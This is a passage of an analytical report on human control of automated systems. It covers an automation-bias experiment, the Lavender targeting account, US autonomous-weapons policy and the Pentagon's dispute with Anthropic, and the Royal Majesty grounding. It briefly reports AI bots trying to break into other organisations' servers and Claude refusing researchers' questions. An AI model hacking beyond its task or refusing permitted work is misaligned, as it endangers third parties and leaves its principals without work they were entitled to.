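Automation bias may explain why people approve machine recommendations in bulk. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023, published in a journal in 2024) is the largest experiment on this bias in a military setting. It surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones and had five practice rounds. In each of ten further rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify a partly hidden aircraft. In most of these rounds, they then received advice labelled as coming from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was well tested or still in testing.

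Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an algorithm, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a beginner's overconfidence, in which a little knowledge makes people trust the technology too much.

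However, changing an answer is not always a mistake. In practice, participants identified only 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly, barely better than tossing a coin, and someone who is guessing loses little by taking advice. The study is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of how much harm that does.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. To separate bad reliance from good, they looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right.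 For rounds in which it was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimate the rates at 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians, using a statistical model that adjusts for differences such as skill in the practice rounds.

The cadets also responded more to evidence of the adviser's quality. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was still in testing. Whether the adviser was a human or a machine made almost no difference.

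The paper also reports algorithm aversion, the rejection of good machine advice, in 44.4 per cent of rounds for cadets and 45.1 per cent for civilians. These figures are hard to interpret because the number of rounds analysed suggests that the researchers may have included every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the participant already agreed with the algorithm and had nothing to change. Aversion can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

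Military training may explain the cadets' better results, but the study cannot show that it does. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots were widespread, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part. Cadets are also students, and none of them was making a real decision about killing someone.

The experiment's results are probably too reassuring, because its conditions differed from those in the officers' account of Lavender. Participants formed their own view of the aircraft before they heard the advice, whereas the officers started from the machine's answer. The advice in the experiment was wrong about half the time, while Lavender was reportedly right nine times in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies.

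Bias may not be the main explanation. The officers said they knew about the 10 per cent error rate and that the army had essentially asked them to treat Lavender's output as an order. When procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as the officers' account suggests happened here, Kahn and colleagues place the fault with the senior people who wrote the procedures. Training officers to be more sceptical would then do little good unless the army also allowed them to act on their doubts.

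### What the public record cannot settle

The 20-second figure comes from one officer describing his own work early in the war. Nobody outside the army can tell whether it was typical, how long the practice lasted, or whether anyone checked a target's identity again before the strike. The 10 per cent error rate is just as uncertain, because it comes from a sample whose threshold is unknown and depends on whom the checkers counted as belonging to Hamas, a boundary one officer called vague. Applied to 37,000 people, that rate would mean 3,700 wrongly marked, but the true number could be much higher or lower.

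It is also impossible to say how many people died because of Lavender. The Palestinian Health Ministry in Gaza counted about 15,000 deaths in the first six weeks of the war, but some of the decisions the officers described would have killed many civilians even if the software had made no mistakes. These included bombing junior militants at home and accepting up to 20 civilian deaths for each one. There is no comparison with what analysts would have done without the software. They might have found fewer targets and checked them better, or relied on their own looser judgement of who belonged to Hamas.

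The IDF could answer several of these questions if it kept records of how long each reviewer spent on a file, how often reviewers rejected a name, and what the threshold was each day.

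## United States military policy, 2012 to 2026: what people must still decide

In Gaza, according to the officers, the army weakened human review by changing a procedure, without changing the software. The United States publishes some of its rules for weapons that can act by themselves, so outsiders can follow how they have changed. The main one is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, signed in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, a briefing for Congress, dates the latest revision to January 2023.

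### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Campaigners against autonomous weapons want the standard to be meaningful human control instead. The US government interprets judgement as deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, which does not require anyone to operate it by hand. Under this interpretation, an officer exercises judgement when she fires a homing missile at a tank she has identified, even though nobody steers the missile afterwards. A commander also exercises judgement when he decides at noon to run an air-defence battery in automatic mode that night.

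Patriot shows the practical appeal of this wording, because a rule requiring human control over every shot would forbid automatic fire against ballistic missiles. The wording also fits the view that people control machines best when they set goals and limits in advance.

The word "appropriate" is the weak point in the directive's requirement. A US government paper of 2018 called it "a flexible term" and explained that the right amount of judgement can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. That flexibility is sensible, but it does not help a crew recognise when they are exercising too little judgement. The older requirement of "positive human control" over Patriot had the same weakness. The directive's requirement also applies to design, so even if engineers build a system that allows an hour's study of each target, a commander can still tell his staff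 to spend twenty seconds.

The directive is more specific about some of the conditions for effective control than about others.

| Condition | What the directive requires |
|---|---|
| Information | An interface that trained operators can readily understand |
| Skill | Adequate training, tactics and doctrine, with periodic reviews |
| A way to stop | The ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour |
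| Time | Engagements that stay within the timeframe commanders and operators intend, but no minimum time for a person to intervene |

### Reviews before a weapon enters service

The directive counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Weapons that need the directive's special review must pass it twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the project. Before units receive the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman must approve it. The deputy secretary can waive the review if there is an "urgent military need".

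These officials may have months to review a weapon whose crew will have only seconds to make a decision, so the officials hold much of the effective control. They can exercise that control only if they act on what the tests find, which Patriot's developers did not fully do.

The directive requires realistic tests against an enemy who adapts. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask an operator for more input. The 2012 text was meant to prevent "unintended engagements". Its definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, includes damage to people or objects that operators did not mean to target, and unacceptable levels of collateral damage. Because the definition depends on outcomes, an unintended engagement could occur even if a person approved every shot.

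A system must be tested again if its operating state changes, including through machine learning. This rule is harder to follow with commercial AI than with a missile. If a test takes three months and the supplier updates its model every month, the approved version will be about three updates behind when units receive it. Commanders will be tempted to skip either the updates or the tests.

"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system," Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense (2023) when the Pentagon released the revision. Horowitz, who also co-wrote the aircraft-identification experiment, then headed the Pentagon office responsible for policy on emerging capabilities. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles, a flowchart of the decisions officials must make and a working group to guide projects through them. Breaking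 Defense found no major new limits.

Observers disagreed about the purpose of the revised directive. A commentary in Lawfare welcomed its clarity, because the vagueness of the old text had created uncertainty about developing any weapon with a degree of autonomy. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the Pentagon wanted to make it easier to field such weapons. Both may be right, since developers can pass tests faster when they know which ones apply. Congress has since required the Pentagon to report any change to the directive within 30 days, to tell it about waivers, and to submit an annual report on autonomous weapons until 2029.

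### Maven and the software behind the weapon

The directive covers only weapons, but much of the change since 2012 has been in other systems. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to have software pick out objects in drone video, because analysts could not keep up with the footage. Google, an early contractor, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after employees protested.

Maven grew into the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources and helps people choose targets. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg made it a program of record, a formal and lasting part of the Pentagon's plans, according to the think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. He effectively made it the core of a project to connect the sensors and weapons of all the services. Maven began by automating the work of collecting and analyzing information, and it now also influences targeting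 decisions. A person may still approve every target, but the software supplies the information behind that decision and often proposes the target.

Checking targets identified by AI can take a lot of work. Glavcom's *ШІ отримує більше свободи*, a Ukrainian news article citing the Washington Post, reports that the US military used Anthropic's AI model Claude to identify about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds. Spending an hour checking each would have taken 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight-hour shifts. The US military could probably find that many analysts, but the article does not establish how many it assigned or how long they took.

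CSIS argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should include software that selects targets and directs other weapons. The present definition depends on what the operator does, so in principle it could already cover such software, but officials apply it to drones and munitions. The proposal would close a gap if software began to order strikes without approval. It would not have brought Lavender under review, because an officer approved each of its targets, even if the check took only 20 seconds. To cover that case, the rule would have to address the quality of the approval as well as whether there was one.

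### "Any lawful use"

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that contracts with AI suppliers allow the military "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the Pentagon would also reassess its own earlier restraints.

Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that draws on a court opinion, gives the sequence of events. On 24 February, Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and gave him until 27 February to accept the new language. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems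 posed a significant supply chain risk, which allowed him to exclude it from the department's contracts. Three days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's action against its rival, the Associated Press reported (Huamani, 2026, *Judge*).

Anthropic sued in March and had to bring two cases because the government had used two different statutes. In California, District Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the first designation, then ruled it unlawful on 27 August. She found that officials wanted to punish the company for criticising the government and had no articulable basis for believing it would sabotage its model. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that she also cited the Pentagon's continued pursuit of work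 with Anthropic after calling it a risk.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government had to show only that its decision was reasonable. The government's evidence included Claude's refusal to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic's objection that a possible operation would breach the company's terms. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority held that this statute did not require malice on Anthropic's part, while the dissenting judge thought it did.

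The evidence of technical danger was weaker. According to another law firm's analysis, Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude once it was in use. The judges considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates. Anthropic had also resolved the earlier refusals.

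Anthropic won in one court but remained excluded. Emil Michael, an under secretary, had already dismissed a ruling in the company's favour, saying Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk" (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*). In October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, arguing that the decision exposed US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

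### Who should set the limits

The case for the government is that it is accountable. Voters choose the president, Congress controls the budget, and soldiers answer to a chain of command, while nobody elected Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier attached its own conditions, a commander might have to check several companies' terms before an operation, and any of those companies might dispute what its terms meant. CSIS similarly argues that the military should own the software that coordinates its weapons, so that it does not depend on a chief executive's decisions.

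Anthropic's defenders can answer that its two restrictions applied only to its own product, and that the Pentagon was free to buy from another company, which it did. "Any lawful use" is also a looser limit on autonomous weapons than it sounds. The law of armed conflict applies to every weapon, but Directive 3000.09 is a policy that the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. A contract clause is one of the few limits that the department cannot change by itself.

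Such a clause is still fragile, because a company can drop it under commercial pressure or lose the contract to a competitor that never asked for one. It would be better for Congress to decide, and Congress has begun to consider the question. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill so that people keep authority over lethal force.

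The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to reject Anthropic's terms and buy elsewhere. To justify keeping Claude out of contractors' work for the department, the government also has to rely on the claim that a refusal in the middle of an operation is a real danger. The appeals court found that fear reasonable, a lower standard than finding it correct.

### Whether current models are reliable enough

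Amodei objected to "fully autonomous weapons" partly on technical grounds, arguing that the technology was not yet reliable enough. He also argued that people should make the final decision to use force. At a hearing in July, the government's lawyers called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon could not evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They meant this as a reason to distrust the supplier, but it also gives some support to Amodei's technical objection. If the Pentagon cannot examine how a model works, it will struggle to show that the model can tell a soldier from a farmer in untested conditions.

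Glavcom also reports that AI developers have admitted their bots tried to break into other organisations' servers. These incidents happened off the battlefield, but AI that goes beyond its task is dangerous in a weapon.

On the other hand, reliability depends on the task. Recognising a warship in open water is easier for software than finding a militant in a crowded street, and people make mistakes at both. Autonomy may also be the only way to keep drones working when their links are jammed. CSIS points out that most drones depend on a continuous link to an operator, and fall or drift off course when an enemy jams it. In Ukraine, drones already routinely use software that helps them recognise targets and navigate.

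It is less clear how far anyone has gone beyond that. CSIS states that no country has fielded a drone that can do everything by itself, with Russia's V2U the closest, but later in the same paper describes Russia as "already fielding fully autonomous systems". Public error rates for target selection in combat would be more useful than either claim, but neither Anthropic nor the Pentagon appears to have published any. Without them, it is hard to defend either a general ban or general permission on technical grounds. The case for Anthropic's limit then depends on how bad the errors would be and whether anyone could correct them in time.

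### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

While the dispute was in court, the Pentagon approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure US forces use to decide what to fire at. It did not publish the text, but Bloomberg journalists read it and described it in June, in a report that NDTV carried.

The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which "a human initiates actions". A new chapter on the future describes "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war and the progress of adversaries may require "completely autonomous systems". People would move from initiating actions (in the loop) to monitoring them (on the loop), and eventually out of the loop. The first step would change the default in the same way as on the gas pipeline.

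The chapter is a forecast, so it does not authorise a weapon. "Actions" may also include steps far less serious than a strike, such as sending a drone to take another look. Elsewhere, the doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible whatever tools they use. It says "unambiguous ethical guidelines" are needed but does not provide them.

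Asked about the doctrine, a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. That is compatible with a chapter about the future, but much depends on what "critical" means. If it covers only the final approval, the assurance leaves out decisions about which names reach the approver and in what order. Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee meaningful control, since B. in the Lavender investigation was in the loop too.

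The statement also narrows the dispute with Anthropic to what the military might do later and whose consent it would need. If the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself, Anthropic was refusing to permit something the Pentagon was not doing.

Some of the doctrine's proposals could improve human control. One is for AI to compare data from several sources to confirm information about a target. Some targeting experts also want software to check planned targets against public maps and flag discrepancies for a person. Such a check is valuable if it is independent. If the software that proposed a target also confirms it from the same data, an officer may mistake one report for two that agree. According to Central Command, matching reports from two Patriot batteries had a similar effect in 2003.

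The new version also includes more on preventing civilian harm. The Pentagon approved it weeks after announcing an investigation into a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, that killed an estimated 120 children. The school is beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Bloomberg's report does not attribute any role in the strike to AI. The military reportedly used Claude on the first day of the war, but that does not establish that AI played a part in the strike. Unless investigators publish findings on why the school was hit, the strike is not evidence for or against AI in targeting.

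### The June memorandum and the missing revision

On 5 June, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early December, so the latest public version was still the one from 2023. Members of Congress may know more, because the law requires the Pentagon to tell them about changes.

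The memorandum hints at what a revision might contain. It omits the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. An operator on the loop could meet that standard without approving any action beforehand. However, the memorandum does not direct the Pentagon to drop the older phrase, and it keeps commanders accountable for lawful use.

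Definitions may matter as much as standards. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recommends updating the existing categories rather than replacing them. Confusion over what counts as an autonomous weapon also affected the Anthropic dispute, where each side needed to know what the company was refusing. Abroad, the United States resisted stricter wording. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* reports that the country helped remove from a UN draft a requirement that humans verify targets selected by AI.

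The memorandum also addresses the main fear in that dispute. It requires the government to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or block an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without official approval. This protects a unit from losing its software during a battle. It also means that a supplier that discovered a dangerous fault could not withdraw the model on its own and would have to persuade officials to act.

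Those officials are short of staff. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten authorised posts as of February. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026), 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

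The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some for identifying targets. Officials on six projects had identified risks in operational use, those on four reported requirements that did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and those on three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the uncertainty about monitoring is a problem even under the memorandum's own definition of controllability, because people need to monitor a system to correct it.

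### An Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September, Hegseth announced a new command under a four-star officer to build autonomous and robotic systems and supply them to all the services. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes his reason: "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it." Funding had already begun to rise. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group was set up in late 2025 with $225 million, and the request for 2027 was about $54 billion, according to CSIS, or about 240 times as much.

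The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for an initial capability. Vincent writes that Congress must authorise a new command of this kind. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, however, the president can create it under existing law, though its planned budget and purchasing powers may require legislation.

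A permanent command could strengthen human control through dedicated careers in robotics, which could keep operators in the same work long enough to become good at it. Patriot soldiers often moved to other posts before they had become good at their work. The November memo sets 4 December as the target date for directing the services on robotics career fields.

For weapons that shoot down drones, the Pentagon has told officials to treat delay as an operational risk, finish most legal reviews within ten days and give written reasons for any refusal, according to The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Faster approval makes sense for bases under threat from drones, and services need not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless something material has changed. But reviewers who must justify only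 refusals have an incentive to approve. If the Pentagon extended that rule to autonomous weapons generally, it would weaken review, the stage at which people have the most time.

The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed a similar command with authority over operational tests. This would let its operators learn about a weapon's faults early, but the organisation responsible for getting autonomous weapons into service would also be judging whether they were ready.

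## Ship navigation: the Royal Majesty and dependence on satellite positioning

Merchant mariners handed much of their navigation to machines decades ago, in peacetime and with little public argument. On the night of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, carrying 1,509 people from Bermuda to Boston, ran aground about ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Its officers thought they were 17 nautical miles (31 kilometres) farther east, in a deep-water shipping lane. The ship had lost its satellite positioning more than 33 hours earlier, and nobody on the bridge had noticed. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the voyage.

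### A loose cable

The ship left Bermuda at noon on 9 June, after its navigator had tested the equipment and found it in "perfect" condition. Within about an hour, its GPS antenna cable came apart at the connector. Investigators never established why. The cable lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where crew members could trip over it, and somebody had painted over it at least twice.

When the receiver lost the satellite signal, it switched to dead reckoning, as its designers intended. Dead reckoning estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed, so the error grows if wind or current pushes the ship sideways. The receiver signaled the change with a one-second series of chirps and the letters "SOL" and "DR" on a screen about three inches high. It could also have set off a louder external alarm, but nobody had connected one.

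The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using the receiver's position to correct for wind and current. Each message from the receiver included a label for the type of device and a marker showing whether the data were valid. After the cable failed, the receiver kept the GPS label and changed the marker to "invalid", but the autopilot's software checked only the label. Its manufacturer, STN Atlas, had assumed that a GPS receiver without satellite signals would send blank positions or none. Raytheon, which made the receiver, relied on other equipment to check the marker.

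As a further safeguard, the autopilot made its own dead-reckoning estimate of the ship's position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver was also using dead reckoning, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log. They agreed almost exactly however far the ship drifted, so the alarm could not sound.

Wind and sea pushed the ship off its route at an average of about half a knot, slower than walking pace. An automatic logger at the back of the bridge recorded a constant speed of 12.7 knots and a course that switched between south and north, although the ship was heading north-west.

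### The cues the officers explained away

On the second evening, the ship approached the Boston traffic lanes, which a line of buoys marks.

| Time | Cue | Officer's response | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:45 | A buoy appears on radar where the first one should be | The chief officer assumes it is the right buoy, though glare hides it | A different buoy, 15 miles from the right one |
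| From 20:30 | Lookouts report a yellow light, then high red lights | The second officer acknowledges the reports and does nothing | The red lights were on Nantucket's radio towers, not normally visible from the lanes |
| 21:45 | The second buoy has not appeared | The second officer tells the master he has seen it | The ship was nowhere near it |
| After 22:10 | A lookout reports blue and white water ahead | The second officer acknowledges the report and does nothing | Probably waves over a shoal |
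| 22:20 | The ship swerves | The second officer switches to manual steering | Very shallow water, five minutes before the grounding |

The second officer later testified that he had lied about the buoy because he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and thought perhaps the radar had missed it. He had come to judge everything else by the GPS display, including what the lookouts could see.

The master repeatedly asked about the buoys, visited the bridge and had his officers plot the ship's position on a paper chart every hour. The officers took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart matched the screen but was not an independent check on it.

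The crew could get an independent position from Loran-C, a radio navigation system that used stations on land. The chief officer testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to believe, because at half a knot the ship would have drifted about 14 miles by then, and Loran-C gave the correct position after the grounding. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

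The officers had also left the depth alarm at zero, its harbour setting. At the usual setting of three metres under the keel, it might have warned them up to 40 minutes before the grounding. Tugs freed the ship the next day. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

### Plenty of time, and a working wheel

The officers were on the loop throughout and clearly had two of the four conditions of effective control. They had more than a day to find the error, whereas the Patriot crews of 2003 had a minute at most. They could also stop the autopilot with almost no downside, as the second officer did when the ship swerved.

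It is less clear whether the officers had the information they needed. The Loran-C receiver on the bridge showed the correct position throughout, but the autopilot accepted only one source of position at a time and could not display both for comparison. The most convincing display, a map showing the ship exactly on its route, was wrong, and the warning was a few small letters. The officers said they knew what the letters meant but had not seen them.

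The officers mainly lacked skill in using the ship's integrated bridge. They were experienced sailors who knew how to identify a buoy, and the chief officer had gone to sea in 1971. But none of the four had served on a ship with an integrated bridge before, and the company had given them no classroom or simulator training on it. The second officer had three weeks of on-the-job training and no exam. Probably none of them knew the position alarm could fail in this way, so they treated its silence as evidence that all was well.

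The NTSB blamed the officers' overreliance on automation, the company's training, the design of the bridge system, and the second officer's failure to act on the cues. If the second officer had answered honestly about the buoy, the master might have investigated, but the two other watch officers had also missed the fault, over six watches between them, and so had the master. GPS had worked well for about three years, and they had probably concluded from experience that they didn't need to check it.

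STN Atlas had warned in its manual that a navigator might lose interest in "overseeing a faultlessly functioning system", much as Bainbridge had foreseen in 1983. To remedy this, it proposed automating the supervision too.

### Jamming and spoofing

GPS signals are very weak by the time they reach a ship, so interfering with them is fairly easy. Jamming blocks them with radio noise, so the receiver loses its position and usually triggers a warning. Spoofing uses counterfeit signals to make the receiver calculate a false position, and a good spoof may not trigger a warning.

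The broken cable on the Royal Majesty cut off the satellite signal, as jamming does. But the officers saw a steady, plausible position that was wrong, as the crew of a spoofed ship would.

The ship's position alarm would have worked better against a crude spoof than against a broken cable. If a false signal had suddenly moved the GPS position five miles, that position would have differed from the autopilot's own estimate, which was based on the compass and speed log. A gradual spoof might still have gone undetected, because the autopilot restarted its estimate from the GPS position whenever the two were within 200 metres of each other. A false signal could therefore have shifted both positions in small steps.

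Ships also broadcast their GPS positions to each other to avoid collisions, so a ship whose GPS is spoofed can mislead its neighbours. The United States shut down its Loran-C system, a backup to GPS, in 2010. Officers in American waters can still check GPS against radar, depth soundings and what they see from the bridge.

Two accidents in 2025 show how hard it is to prove that GPS interference was the cause. In May, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground in the Red Sea near Jeddah. Analysts at Windward, a maritime data company, suspected interference because the ship's reported track had jumped around. In June, the tankers Front Eagle and Adalynn collided and caught fire near the Strait of Hormuz during heavy interference in the area, but the United Arab Emirates' energy ministry, citing preliminary information, attributed the collision to a navigational misjudgement by one of the ships.

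Both explanations could be true. A false position can lead an officer to misjudge, but an officer who is watching the radar and the sea can often still avoid an accident. The first explanation is an inference from tracking data and the second is an early official view, so the cause remains uncertain.

In 2026 the same strait became far more dangerous for other reasons. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, printed a resolution of 21 May in its *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). The resolution condemns Iranian attacks on 38 merchant ships and the deaths of at least 11 seafarers. It mentions drones, missiles and mines, but not satellite interference. It also encourages ships to use the recognised traffic lanes once it is safe, and ships need to know their position to do so.

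### Moving the master ashore

An autonomous ship can steer, avoid collisions and follow a route without a person making each decision. Its cameras, radar and other sensors can send data to a remote operations centre on land, where qualified operators monitor the ship and can take control. Shipowners can automate one function at a time. They might start with the watch on the open sea while a crew still handles the ship in harbour. Once no crew remain aboard, the master commands the ship from a desk on land.

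In May 2026, the IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships. The non-mandatory code took effect on 1 July, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). It covers cargo ships but not warships or, for now, passenger ships like the Royal Majesty. PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* (2026) reports that fully crewless or remotely operated ships are still few, though more are being tested.

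Under the code, every ship has one human master at any time, who is responsible for its safe operation whatever the machine is doing. The master may be ashore, but must be on board if anyone else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, and each must have enough time to understand the situation before taking over. These rules prevent a gap in formal responsibility, but whether the master has effective control depends on other provisions.

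| Condition | What the code recommends |
|---|---|
| Time | "Ample time" for people to understand the situation and take over |
| Information | Accurate, timely and sufficient data, with indicators that let operators verify the system's output |
| Skill | Qualifications at least equal to those for seafarers, plus training in remote operations |
| A way to stop | An override that is simple, independent of the system it controls, and immediate |

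On paper, the code describes effective control more fully than the Pentagon's directive does, particularly on time. Its standard is also very demanding, because operators should "always be able and prepared to take over" an autonomous function without putting its outcome at risk, and people who mostly monitor tend to lose the skills they need for that. The code recommends training and emergency drills, but it also lets a country count remote work as sea service when an operator renews a certificate, so some future masters may go years without standing a watch at sea.

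One centre may control several ships. A person watching six of them has an average of ten minutes an hour for each, and may have to deal with two emergencies at once. The code suggests that authorities may need to review their approval when a centre adds a second ship, but sets no general limit on how many ships a centre may control.

### When the machine has to notice its own failure

Under the code, an autonomous ship should enter a "fallback state" when it can no longer operate within the conditions its designers allowed for. Engineers must define this state in advance, be able to test it and assess its risks. The ship might slow down, hold position or drop anchor. Losing the connection to shore can also trigger the fallback state, since the master's override command could not reach the ship.

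A fallback state differs from manual fallback, in which people run the ship themselves. The code says that if the navigation system fails, it should be possible to operate the ship safely "by alternative means". With a crew on board, that could mean an officer at the wheel with a chart and a radar. Without a crew, it probably means a second automated system or remote control, and both may depend on the same satellites and sensors as the system that failed.

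These fallback arrangements work only if a person or a system detects the failure. Until minutes before the grounding, the Royal Majesty's autopilot calculated that the ship was exactly on course. A similar autopilot on a crewless ship would have detected no failure, and so would not have entered a fallback state. The code calls for systems that can detect when they are outside their design limits, and for enough redundancy to cope with failures. But its navigation chapter does not explicitly require ships to compare satellite positions with an independent source, which was the most important check missing in 1995. Ships must still meet IMO's existing navigation rules, and a careful national authority could require this comparison before approving a ship.

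There is time to add one. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the organization plans to work in December 2026 on a trial phase for countries to gather experience with the code, and to develop a mandatory version in 2028. The shipping news site gCaptain reports that IMO aims to adopt that version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Deliberate spoofing trials would be a good use of the years before then.

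### Whether automated navigation prevents more accidents than it causes

Supporters of automation can reply that people were never very good at navigating ships. DNV, a society that sets technical standards for ships, began working on bridge design in the early 1970s because human error caused so many groundings and collisions. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver, while it worked, was accurate to within 100 metres in any weather and at any hour. When it failed, it switched to dead reckoning, which sailors had used for centuries. Those sailors knew that their estimates drifted, so they looked for landmarks to correct them. The officers of the Royal Majesty did not know they were relying on dead reckoning, so they did not check their position with the same care.

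Figures for ship losses are consistent with this reply. The insurer Allianz counted 27 large ships lost worldwide in 2024, compared with more than 200 a year in the 1990s. Better navigation probably contributed, but so did newer ships, stricter inspections and better weather forecasts, and the totals don't show how much each contributed. They also leave out most of the relevant accidents. The Royal Majesty would not count as a loss, because it was carrying passengers again two weeks after the grounding. A better test would compare groundings and collisions per voyage on ships with more and less automation, allowing for their age and route.

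The grounding is partly an argument for more automation. GPS and Loran-C were both already sending their positions to the autopilot, and simple software could have compared them. If an alarm had been set to sound when the positions differed by two miles, which allows for Loran-C's errors near Bermuda, a drift of half a knot would have triggered it within about six hours. The officers would then have had more than a day to correct their course. Software does this kind of repetitive checking better than people, as long as its sources are independent.

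Interference weakens the case somewhat, because one jammer can affect every ship within range, whereas a tired officer usually endangers only one. A fleet that is safer on average could still have several accidents on the same night. The evidence supports keeping GPS and autopilots and adding independent checks, but it gives much less support to removing people from the bridge, at least near the coast. On the Royal Majesty, for example, the lookouts saw the lights of Nantucket about two hours before the ship ran aground.

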